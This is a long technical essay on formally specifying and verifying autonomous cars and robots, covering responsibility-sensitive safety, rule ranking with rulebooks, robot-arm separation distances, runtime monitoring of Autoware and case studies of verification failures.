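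With 19 worked examples to imitate, the model translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly. It translated 11 correctly when it received the rules in simplified, more regular English. The best method, with 15 correct, gave no examples but had the model identify who must do what and describe the road scene in words before writing the code. With so few rules, the differences between the methods are uncertain.

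Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in a car. One version of a rule described a lane for traffic going straight or turning left as a lane for traffic doing both. Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods failed to link the ban to the narrow lane. Prolog has no operators for time, so rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans. Programs with such mistakes still run, so Zin and colleagues want human experts to check the results.

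The study used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in logic, but they do not solve the problem of vague law. When a rule called for a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often produced a predicate named "safe distance" without a number. A more capable model could propose a number, but somebody with authority would still have to accept it.

### When rules conflict

Even exact rules can contradict each other. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the only lane on the car's side of a Texas road, next to a solid line that marks a no-passing zone. One section of the Texas code lets drivers move left of the centre to get round an obstruction if they yield to oncoming traffic. Another forbids driving to the left of such a line, and its only stated exception is for certain left turns. Read literally, the second section requires the car to wait until the van moves. German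 law has similar conflicts. Esterle and colleagues found that the rule that cars should merge in turn where a lane ends contradicts the right of way, and that the law does not rank one above the other.

Rulebooks rank rules explicitly. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that scores a course of events, giving zero if the rule is obeyed and a higher score the worse the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid a crash.

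The designers then rank the rules, but they may leave some pairs unranked. A course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. So a car may break a rule only for the sake of a more important one.

Censi and colleagues work through a case much like the van, with four possible paths and four rules. For simplicity, they score violations of the first three rules as 0 or 1:

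| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| Cross the line with a wider detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose the rule against staying blocked ranks highest and the preference for short paths lowest, with the rules on clearance and the lane line in between, unranked against each other. Stopping behind the van is then the worst choice, and the wider detour is worse than simply crossing the line. But the rulebook does not determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross. The car squeezes past if the designers rank the line above clearance, and crosses if they rank clearance higher. Tests on nuTonomy's research car produced both behaviours.

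This example leaves out oncoming traffic. To handle it, designers would put a rule against collisions at the top, so the car would not cross while another vehicle was coming. But adding a rule at the top can reverse earlier choices. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule below all the others, or ranking two rules that had no order between them, never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already has. A government could therefore issue a short rulebook of essential rules, and manufacturers could add their own underneath without overriding it.

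Whoever sets the ranking also decides whose interests come first. In another test, the planner received false data showing that two slow vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and so a gentler impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. That ranking reduced the company's liability but made the crash harder.

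Censi and colleagues think engineers should not make such choices alone, and that national regulation should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate. They consider only human safety's place at the top settled. At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". If a language model translated those 200 rules with the 75 percent accuracy that Zin and colleagues measured, about 50 would be wrong.

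One fixed ranking may not be enough either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for autonomous driving, includes rankings that change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may rank progress above staying on its own side of the road. In dense traffic, a car may need to give more weight to making its intentions clear, because hesitation confuses other drivers. Each change needs its own predicate, and a vehicle that misjudged the situation would apply the wrong ranking.

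### Expectations that no law states

Traffic law covers only part of what people expect, and many robots work in settings with no equivalent of a highway code. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) collects the open problems from a workshop of British researchers in engineering, psychology, sociology and other fields. It concludes that specifying what autonomous systems should do "remains more a craft" than a science.

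Some of the examples Abeywickrama and colleagues give are rules written in ordinary language. The UK Highway Code asks drivers to return to the left promptly after overtaking, but without cutting in, and not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car complies with the second rule depends on how the other driver reacts, so the rule, like "never collide", needs assumed limits on what others do. Human learners spend much of their training on special cases of such rules, and the driving test checks that they interpret the rules roughly as everyone else does. Abeywickrama and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for machines.

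Requirements for robots are often hard to write because they depend on the person being helped. A robot that helps people dress has to decide when to help as well as how, and the right moment depends on what the person can do and intends to do. Engineers can set an exact limit on the force the arm may apply to a sleeve, but they cannot specify in advance what a patient will want on a given morning, so the robot has to estimate it from sparse observations. People also need to see that the robot is safe before they will trust it, and a force limit does not ensure that they will see this.

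In disaster relief, Abeywickrama and colleagues want designers to specify social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural rules from the start. These rules may change during the emergency as different people and organisations arrive. For swarms of small robots, a specification for each robot does not determine what the whole group will do.

### Is a core of hard rules enough?

Many researchers doubt that anyone can fully specify reasonable conduct. Leahy and colleagues observe that conduct people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to express as requirements. The school bus rule supports their observation. It takes up a few lines of a statute that legislators meant to be strict, yet formalising it required decisions about distances, gestures, road markings and police authority. Broader duties, such as driving considerately, would require many more decisions.

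Censi and colleagues take the opposing view, that nobody needs a complete specification. They follow the maxim that "good specifications specify little", and want a few firm rules at the top of the rulebook with wide freedom beneath them. Lower rules can come from data, so a car could learn from local drivers how much room to leave around a parked van, while the safety rules above still take precedence. Censi and colleagues claim that this protects safety even if someone tampers with the training data. The ranking does keep the safety rules first, but the protection also depends on the car correctly recognising when a safety rule applies.

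As with the robot's stop button, a core of hard rules is enough if the developer claims only that the system follows them. A number, a map or a ruling from a regulator can close most of the gaps in the school bus rule, and people clearly want the resulting rule. But following the core rules does not show that a car or robot behaves acceptably. A car could obey every rule against collisions and still block a street all afternoon while stopped behind a delivery van, and a care robot could stay within its force limit while pulling at someone's sleeve without warning.

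The two views disagree most about exceptions. Those who favour a hard core of rules need them to hold almost without exception, since every exception raises the question of what is reasonable again. This works better for limits on speed, force and distance than for rules about signals and right of way, which other people can suspend by waving a car through. For signal and right-of-way rules, the developer has to publish the chosen definitions and numbers as well as the formula, so that regulators and the public can object to them before the car is on the road.

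## Safe distance: a property proved from stated assumptions

Following distance is easier to specify than most of driving because a car can measure the gap ahead and use simple physics to calculate whether it could stop in time. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) built a safety model for all of driving on such calculations, which they call responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). All three work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

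Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to counting test miles. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It starts from five informal rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The researchers chose exact versions of these rules that would match people's sense of careful driving, let traffic flow and allow a proof of safety.

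### Deriving the distance

Suppose two cars drive in the same direction in one lane, the rear car at speed v₁ and the front car at speed v₂. The front car suddenly brakes. RSS assumes four limits:

- ρ is the longest time the rear car takes to react.
- a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b₁ is the least it brakes afterwards.
- b₂ is the most the front car brakes.

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole reaction time. It covers v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v₁ + aρ, from which it needs another (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ to stop. The front car stops after v₂²/2b₂. The gap at the start must make up the difference:

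d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.4 metres while reacting, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres.

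If the engineers assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 28.9 metres and the minimum gap to about 14. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the original gap and about 3,700 at the shorter one. Under the original assumption, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds nearly 4 metres to the gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to designs that run some driving functions on computers outside the car. These designs would need a larger gap because the reaction time would have to include any network delay.

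### Why the distance is enough

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof has to rule out a collision before then. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) does this by going through the possible speeds of the two cars over time. If the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, then once it is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula covers both.

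This argument fails if the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, modelled such cases and found that the original analysis had missed the problem. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in less space. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car while reacting and another 1.5 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for these cases.

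A gap that is safe at one moment can become unsafe later, so RSS also prescribes a "proper response" for when the gap falls below d. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the reaction time, and must then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof is by induction on the moments when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe from such a moment on, the cars never touch. Otherwise, there is a first moment when it becomes unsafe, and the gap is then still just large enough for the proper response to work. The response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap before setting off. The car therefore either stays where it is or reaches another safe moment without a collision, and the argument repeats from that moment.

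In traffic with many cars, a car following RSS can consider each of the others separately. Each one limits how much the car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. This works only because the rules Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If they did, a car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

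*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu et al., 2023) divides the claim that RSS prevents collisions into two parts. The conditional safety lemma is that no collision happens if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules, and the rule compliance assumption is that they do comply. Proving the lemma requires no knowledge of the software inside each car. The assumption needs other support, such as traffic law, engineering and observation of drivers. In Jackson's formula E, S ⊢ R, the assumption that other drivers comply belongs to E, and no proof about the car's own software can establish it.

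### Machine-checked proofs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs for human readers. According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), their paper included no model that a computer could process, and an earlier study found RSS properties hard to check with fully automatic tools. A person can instead supply the main idea of a proof and have a computer check every step.

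Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The main idea of their proof is an invariant. If x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the rear and front cars, the condition is that

x₁ + v₁²/2b₁ ≤ x₂ + v₂²/2b₂

together with x₁ ≤ x₂. In words, if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. When the gap is at least d, the rear car can do anything the rules permit for one reaction time without breaking this condition. When the gap is smaller, braking preserves it.

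Strauss and Mitsch also proved that d is the smallest safe distance. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour the rules allow leads to a crash. They proved the corresponding results for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the figures used above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the smallest safe distance for oncoming cars is about 136 metres.

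The proofs do not carry over directly to sideways movement. A car driving forwards has to stop and change gear before it can reverse, so Strauss and Mitsch could treat each combination of directions separately. But a car drifting left can start drifting right without pausing. Cars also sway slightly all the time, so RSS needs a tolerance to decide when a car counts as having stopped moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a written proof that covers sideways movement too, but Strauss and Mitsch left a machine-checked one to future work. Their model also omits tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion harder to reason about.

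Junctions need their own rules. Haydon and colleagues considered a car turning across the path of an oncoming one. They wrote a separate model of each car's position, speed and reaction time, and a program combined the two. The program then worked backwards from states where both cars are in the crossing area to find the starting positions and speeds from which the turning car could stay safe by braking as hard as possible. This took a couple of minutes and a few hints from the researchers.

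The resulting condition was tested in 23,328 simulations, covering 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds with eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each. The condition classed 2,296 combinations as safe, and none of them led to a collision. Of the 620 it classed as unsafe, 558 led to at least one collision and 62 did not, so it raised few false alarms.

The simulations make the same assumptions as the proof, so they cannot show whether real drivers behave as assumed. For instance, the oncoming car always brakes within 0.3 seconds of the turning car entering the crossing area, and there are no pedestrians. But junctions do seem to need special treatment. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in which a simulated car with an RSS software library still behaved dangerously at a junction, because the library applied essentially the following-distance rule.

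### Four hard cases

The guarantee breaks most directly if the front car hits a wall, because it then slows far more sharply than b₂ allows. Hasuo excludes such events from the model, giving the example of a comet suddenly stopping a car. With the figures above, a rear car at the minimum gap of 43 metres would hit the wreck at 14 m/s in the worst case. At the 14-metre gap, it would hit at the full 20 m/s.

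The larger gap gives some protection beyond what the proof guarantees. A car that keeps a gap of 43 metres because it assumes it will brake at 4 m/s² would stop about 8 metres short of the wreck if it braked at 8 m/s² and did not accelerate first. Engineers could also extend the proof to cover the wall by letting b₂ be infinite, which raises the minimum gap to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

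On ice, a car may not be able to brake as hard as the proof assumes. If it can slow at only 1 m/s² while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry patch, the minimum gap rises to more than 200 metres. Koopman and colleagues point out that this can happen on a single stretch of road, when the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the one behind is slightly to the side of it. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, they calculated minimum gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on the cars' braking limits, so always keeping the largest gap would be impractical in good conditions.

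RSS requires the car to respond to pedestrians it cannot see, such as one hidden behind a parked car, but lets it assume that they will not behave unreasonably, for example by moving faster than a set limit. Koopman and colleagues observe that if a car had to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle, there would be gridlock all day. How fast the car may go therefore depends on the speed limit assumed for hidden pedestrians and on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, but on some roads with a pavement they let cars assume that nobody will suddenly run out. Whether the robotaxi in Santa Monica was going too fast under RSS depends on which description fits a street outside a school at drop-off time, and that cannot be determined from the formulas.

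The fourth case is a cut-in, when a car changes lanes into a gap that is too short. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. In a cut-in, that is usually the sideways distance, so the car changing lanes has to stop moving across, and the car that has stayed in its lane has to avoid moving towards it.

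If the intruder continues, the other car must brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page explains that this duty overrides rules about lane lines and road shoulders. Braking or swerving may not be enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the intruder settles 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². With the same worst-case figures as before, the rear car hits it at about 14 m/s, and the intruder is responsible under RSS.

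Under RSS, sometimes neither car is responsible for a crash. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. Under RSS, the rear car could assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead of it. The front car broke that rule but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such accidents have no clear culprit, but prove that none would happen if everyone followed the rules.

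### Blame, numbers and traffic

The hard cases lead to the main objection to RSS, that it defines who is to blame for a crash but does not ensure that nobody is hurt. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a self-driving car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This claim depends on RSS's own definition of responsibility, though a reader might take it as a promise about injuries. A company also has a financial reason to prefer such a definition. Hasuo presents the clearer boundary of liability as a benefit, since uncertainty about liability discourages manufacturers from deploying autonomous cars.

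Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can guarantee the absence of crashes, since its neighbours on a motorway can always drive into it. The duty to swerve or brake also goes beyond avoiding blame, because it applies when somebody else has made the mistake. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a proof of zero accidents. But passengers and pedestrians also care about crashes that are somebody else's fault, and people need evidence from the road as well as a proof to learn how often those crashes happen and how severe they are.

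Another objection is that the four numbers determine almost everything. The same formula required 43 metres in one case and 14 in another, and both results are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that the numbers control the balance between safety and usefulness. They want regulators to set them, and suggest different values for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a society accepts.

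Koopman and colleagues propose to divide a car's operating conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry roads at 54 to 56 mph, or hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. It might switch to the ice set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. Each proof still holds for the conditions in its set, but the car may choose the wrong set. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for this research and employed one of the three authors. Their paper is still one of the most detailed lists of ways the assumptions can fail.

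*VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that if the formula's parameters are fixed at the design stage, they are either unsafe or too cautious once road conditions vary. It uses a model trained on images and text to adjust them continuously to the scene. The formula stays as simple as before, but the guarantee now also depends on whether this learned model's assessment of the road is correct.

The last objection is that a careful car will hold up traffic. More than a third of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings followed too closely. If an autonomous car leaves a 43-metre gap among such drivers, other cars will move into the gap, and the autonomous car will have to drop back each time. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, and describes this conservatism as desirable for deployed cars.

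In *Vision Zero* (2019), RSS's developers reply that they designed it to allow agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block traffic. They argue that an autonomous car needs a shorter gap than a human driver because it reacts faster and can brake more effectively. The 14-metre gap depends entirely on the braking performance that the car's designers assume, so this reply is convincing only if the car can brake that well with worn tyres and on the road surface of the day.

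### Who sets the numbers, and who uses RSS

Developers of all such safety models, including RSS, have to make assumptions about other road users, so the engineering association IEEE published a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. For each of a set of common situations, it lists the quantities for which a developer must assume a limit. In car following, for example, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. For a junction with a blocked view, the list includes how hard hidden people and vehicles may accelerate or brake, and how quickly they may change direction.

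The standard mostly identifies what needs a limit and leaves others to choose the value. An overview by IEEE (2022) found only two such values in regulations at the time. One came from a German rule that lets an autonomous car assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using this figure instead of 8 m/s² would lengthen the 43-metre gap to 48 metres. The overview also lists measurements of pedestrian speed. In one laboratory study, people walked at up to 1.8 m/s and jogged at up to 4 m/s, so a safety guarantee that assumes pedestrians only walk does not cover a child who runs.

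In April 2025, IEEE added IEEE 3321, a guide to applying the standard, and in May 2026 it added an amendment that covers more situations and types of road user. According to an IEEE status report (2026), the working group has eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Their membership shows that the industry takes the question seriously, but not which values each company uses or whether any of them uses RSS.

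Mobileye still uses RSS, and listed it among its main technologies in an announcement about the ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving van due in 2026. The company also plans to run about 100 driverless robotaxis of its own in a US city from 2027. Its *AV Safety* blog reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Mobileye's safety approach for driverless operation in May 2026. To find out what RSS guarantees in these vehicles, an outsider would need the values of ρ, a, b₁ and b₂ and the evidence that the vehicles meet them. Other developers can use the RSS distance without adopting Mobileye's driving software, to trigger a monitor that takes over from the main planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one such design.

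### The same calculation for a robot arm

Factories use a similar formula for robot arms that work near people without a fence. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, whose requirements the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 took over. The robot tracks the distance to the nearest person and must slow down or stop before it falls below a minimum:

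S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z₁ + Z₂

The standard writes the last two terms as Z_d and Z_r. In this example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then slows at a constant rate, stopping after another 0.3 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that designers must assume if the system does not measure how fast people move. The last three values in the table are illustrative.

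| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Sᵣ | How far the arm moves while the system reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Sₛ | How far the arm moves while stopping | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | 0.10 |
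| Z₁ | Possible error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor | 0.10 |
| Z₂ | Possible error in the robot's own position | Depends on the robot | 0.01 |
| S | Minimum separation | Sum | 1.10 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm reduces both how far it travels while stopping and how much time the person has to approach. At half the speed, with the same braking rate, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the minimum separation falls to about 0.70 metres. A robot can therefore keep working slowly as somebody comes closer, and stop only when they are very near.

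The robot formula relies less on other people than RSS does. RSS subtracts the front car's stopping distance because that car keeps moving forward as it brakes. The robot formula subtracts nothing for the person's movement, because it assumes that the person keeps walking straight towards the robot. It relies only on the person not exceeding the assumed speed. Stopping is also a better fallback for an arm bolted to a factory floor than for a car on a motorway, although a person may still walk into the stationary arm.

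The robot formula also has explicit terms for sensor error, whereas the RSS distance assumes exact measurements of both speeds and the gap. If a car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 20 m/s when it is 19, the 43-metre gap is about 2.4 metres too short, so designers have to add a margin. Neither formula helps if the sensors miss the person or vehicle altogether, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out for RSS.

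The robot's guarantee is strong partly because a factory can train its workers and keep visitors out. In a school corridor, 1.6 m/s would be a poor assumption about how fast people move. If the same arm rode on a mobile base and had to allow for children running at 4 m/s, its minimum separation at full speed would be over 2 metres. In a busy corridor, it would be stopped for much of the day.

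## From a proved model to the software that runs

A proof about safe distances uses equations of motion, but software controls the real machine. That software may round numbers, act late because the processor is busy, or contain a programming mistake. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the program matches the model they proved safe.

### A one-line controller

Differential dynamic logic is a language for models that combine software decisions with physical motion. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for the RSS distance, checks proofs written in this logic.

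Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall at distance d and chooses a new speed v at least every T seconds. Its controller is one line:

v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ∧ vT ≤ d)

The first part sets v to any number at all. The question mark discards every choice that fails the test in brackets, so the robot may pick any speed that cannot take it past the wall before its next decision. A second line describes the motion:

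t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

The distance shrinks at the rate v while a clock t runs, for at most T seconds. Let α stand for both lines, repeated any number of times. Engineers can then state two kinds of property:

d ≥ 0 → [α] d ≥ 0

d ≥ 0 → ⟨α⟩ d ≤ 0.1

The box formula means that if the robot starts in front of the wall, then after every possible run of α it is still in front of the wall or just touching it. The diamond formula means that at least one run brings the robot within 0.1 metres of the wall. Researchers usually call this a liveness property, but it is weaker than "the robot eventually gets there", because α also allows the robot to stand still forever.

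There are infinitely many runs, so the proof of the box formula uses a loop invariant, d ≥ 0, which is true at the start. If it is true before a round, the distance t seconds into the round is d − vt. This is at least d − vT, which the test ensures is not negative, so every round preserves the invariant. Proving the diamond formula requires only one suitable run, such as driving at d/T for T seconds.

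A robot that needs time to brake requires a stronger invariant, that it always has room to stop. If it brakes at rate b, this means d ≥ v²/(2b).

Suppose a programmer sets v to d/T, with T at 0.1 seconds, and another program delays the next decision by 0.05 seconds. The robot hits the wall. The proof is still correct, but the delay means that this robot no longer fits the model.

### How closely Autoware follows its model

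*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures how often real driving software stays within a proved model. Autoware is an open-source driving system used in research and in some deployed vehicles. Its planner produces a list of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed, and its controller turns them into steering and acceleration commands.

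The controller steers by "pure pursuit", aiming for a point further along the path and following the arc that leads there. If the point is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the arc has curvature 2y/(x² + y²). For a point 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, the arc's radius is about 50 metres. A separate routine adjusts the acceleration according to the current and accumulated speed errors.

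Ishii first wrote a detailed model of this controller, but its trigonometric functions made proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. A simpler model, adapted from earlier work on ground robots, describes the waypoint's position relative to the car. It allows any curvature and acceleration as long as the waypoint lies within a margin ε of the arc, the acceleration stays within limits, and the car is either already in the target speed range or has enough distance left to reach it.

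Ishii proved a box formula and a diamond formula for the simpler model. The box formula means that, in every run, the waypoint stays within the margin and the car's speed is in the target range whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint. The diamond formula means that, as long as the car is moving forward with the waypoint ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings it to the waypoint at the right speed. A further proof by hand showed that the detailed model behaves like the simpler one if the conditions hold at the start and every command meets them.

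That left the software itself. Ishii modified Autoware to record its waypoints, commands and vehicle state, and ran it on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. One simulator used simple equations of motion, and the other, AWSIM, used a more detailed physics engine. A script divided the recordings into stretches that each led to one waypoint, and checked the conditions at every step. With tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

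| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No stretch that met every condition missed its waypoint at any tolerance Ishii tried, which is good evidence that the proof and the monitors are consistent with each other. But about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator, and more than a fifth in AWSIM, fell outside the proved model, so the proof doesn't cover them. One cause was acceleration, which the controller's settings limited to 1 m/s². It reached 2.5 m/s² in the recordings, above the 1.5 m/s² that the model allowed.

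The tolerances are also the study's estimate of Autoware's accuracy. With a position tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of stretches in the top row fell to 64 percent in the simple simulator and 44 percent in AWSIM. Ishii concluded that tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres for position and 0.8 m/s for speed matched the software best, because over 98 percent of the stretches that reached their waypoint then met every other condition too. Other proofs have to allow for such errors. If a planner calculated the 43-metre following distance from a planned speed of 20 m/s, but the car was going 0.8 m/s faster, the gap would be nearly 5 metres too short.

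The study covers a small part of Autoware, which has four stages (perception, planning, control and the vehicle interface). Ishii verified one program in the control stage, using one of that program's two steering methods. The analysis excludes 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording because planning or control failed. Ishii also left collision avoidance for later work, so a controller that met every condition would still follow a path through a pedestrian if the planner drew one.

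### A robot arm whose hardware fell short

The space-debris arm, which engineers verified after building it, shows other ways a model and a machine can differ. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the arm's Python software, which converts a depth camera's view of a rocket nozzle into a cloud of points, filters the cloud and chooses where to grip. The researchers translated the relevant parts by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies what each procedure requires and what it ensures, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets this specification.

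The researchers used Dafny for five of the 20 requirements, including that the filtered point cloud is never empty. The Python program filters the cloud with library functions that Dafny lacks, so they wrote simplified substitutes. To complete the proof, they made one substitute return the original cloud if filtering would remove every point. The proof therefore applies to the substitute, not to the library function that the arm runs. Dafny also treats decimal numbers as exact, whereas a computer normally rounds them.

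Monitors covered some of this gap by checking eight requirements, including the one about the empty cloud, against recorded messages from the arm. Three other requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One of these was that the target had to be motionless before contact. The experiments met it because nobody had set the target moving, but in orbit the system would need a way to check.

To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported a violation.

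The monitors also found two unplanned violations. The arm was supposed to pull the target back by 0.3 to 0.5 metres with a grip of 180 newtons, and it did so in simulation. On the physical testbed, the arm's own safety mode enforced a shorter pull, and the gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, its maximum force. The researchers relaxed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments and similar cases. The revised force is reasonable for this target, but a heavier piece of debris might need a firmer grip.

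*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) contrasts this project with others that used formal methods from the beginning. If the researchers had written and checked the force requirement before choosing a gripper, they could have bought a stronger one.

### What the proof added after Alice failed

A protective hardware limit also contributed to the failure of Alice, a Caltech team's driverless van, in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition. Alice completed two of its three qualifying tasks. In the third, which involved left turns into traffic, it began stopping and starting in the middle of an intersection and nearly caused a collision. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) report that it was disqualified.

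The van, Alice, limited its steering at low speed to protect the steering system. When the planner commanded a sharp turn, Alice couldn't follow the path closely. The obstacle-avoidance software reacted to the deviation by braking, which tightened the steering limit. The planner then produced an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated. Over 300 miles of test driving and thousands of hours of simulation had not revealed the problem. Each component had passed its own tests, but according to Mitra and colleagues, the team had based those tests on informal assumptions about the other components.

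After the team had found the cause, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues set out to prove in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* that a model of the van never strays more than a fixed distance from its path. The distance limit alone is not an invariant, because a van at the edge of the permitted strip and pointing outwards will leave it. They had to add limits on the van's heading and speed, including a minimum speed below which it could not steer enough.

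The invariant holds only under conditions on the rest of the software. The planner may demand a sharp turn only after a sufficiently long straight segment, which gives the van time to line up with its path. Braking may begin only if

v > φ/δ + cΔ

and must end before the speed falls below that value. Here φ is the steering angle the van must still be able to reach, δ is the angle it can steer per unit of speed, c is the braking rate and Δ is the time between control decisions. For example, if δ is 0.1 radians for each metre per second, a steering angle of 0.3 radians requires a speed of at least 3 m/s, plus whatever speed the van may lose before the next decision.

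The proof made the conflict measurable by showing that the sharper the turns the planner is allowed to command, the higher the speed below which the van must not brake. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues acknowledge that the team had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. Attempting the proof earlier might have exposed this problem, since it would have required a stated limit on braking. But choosing the right model is much easier after a failure has shown which components matter.

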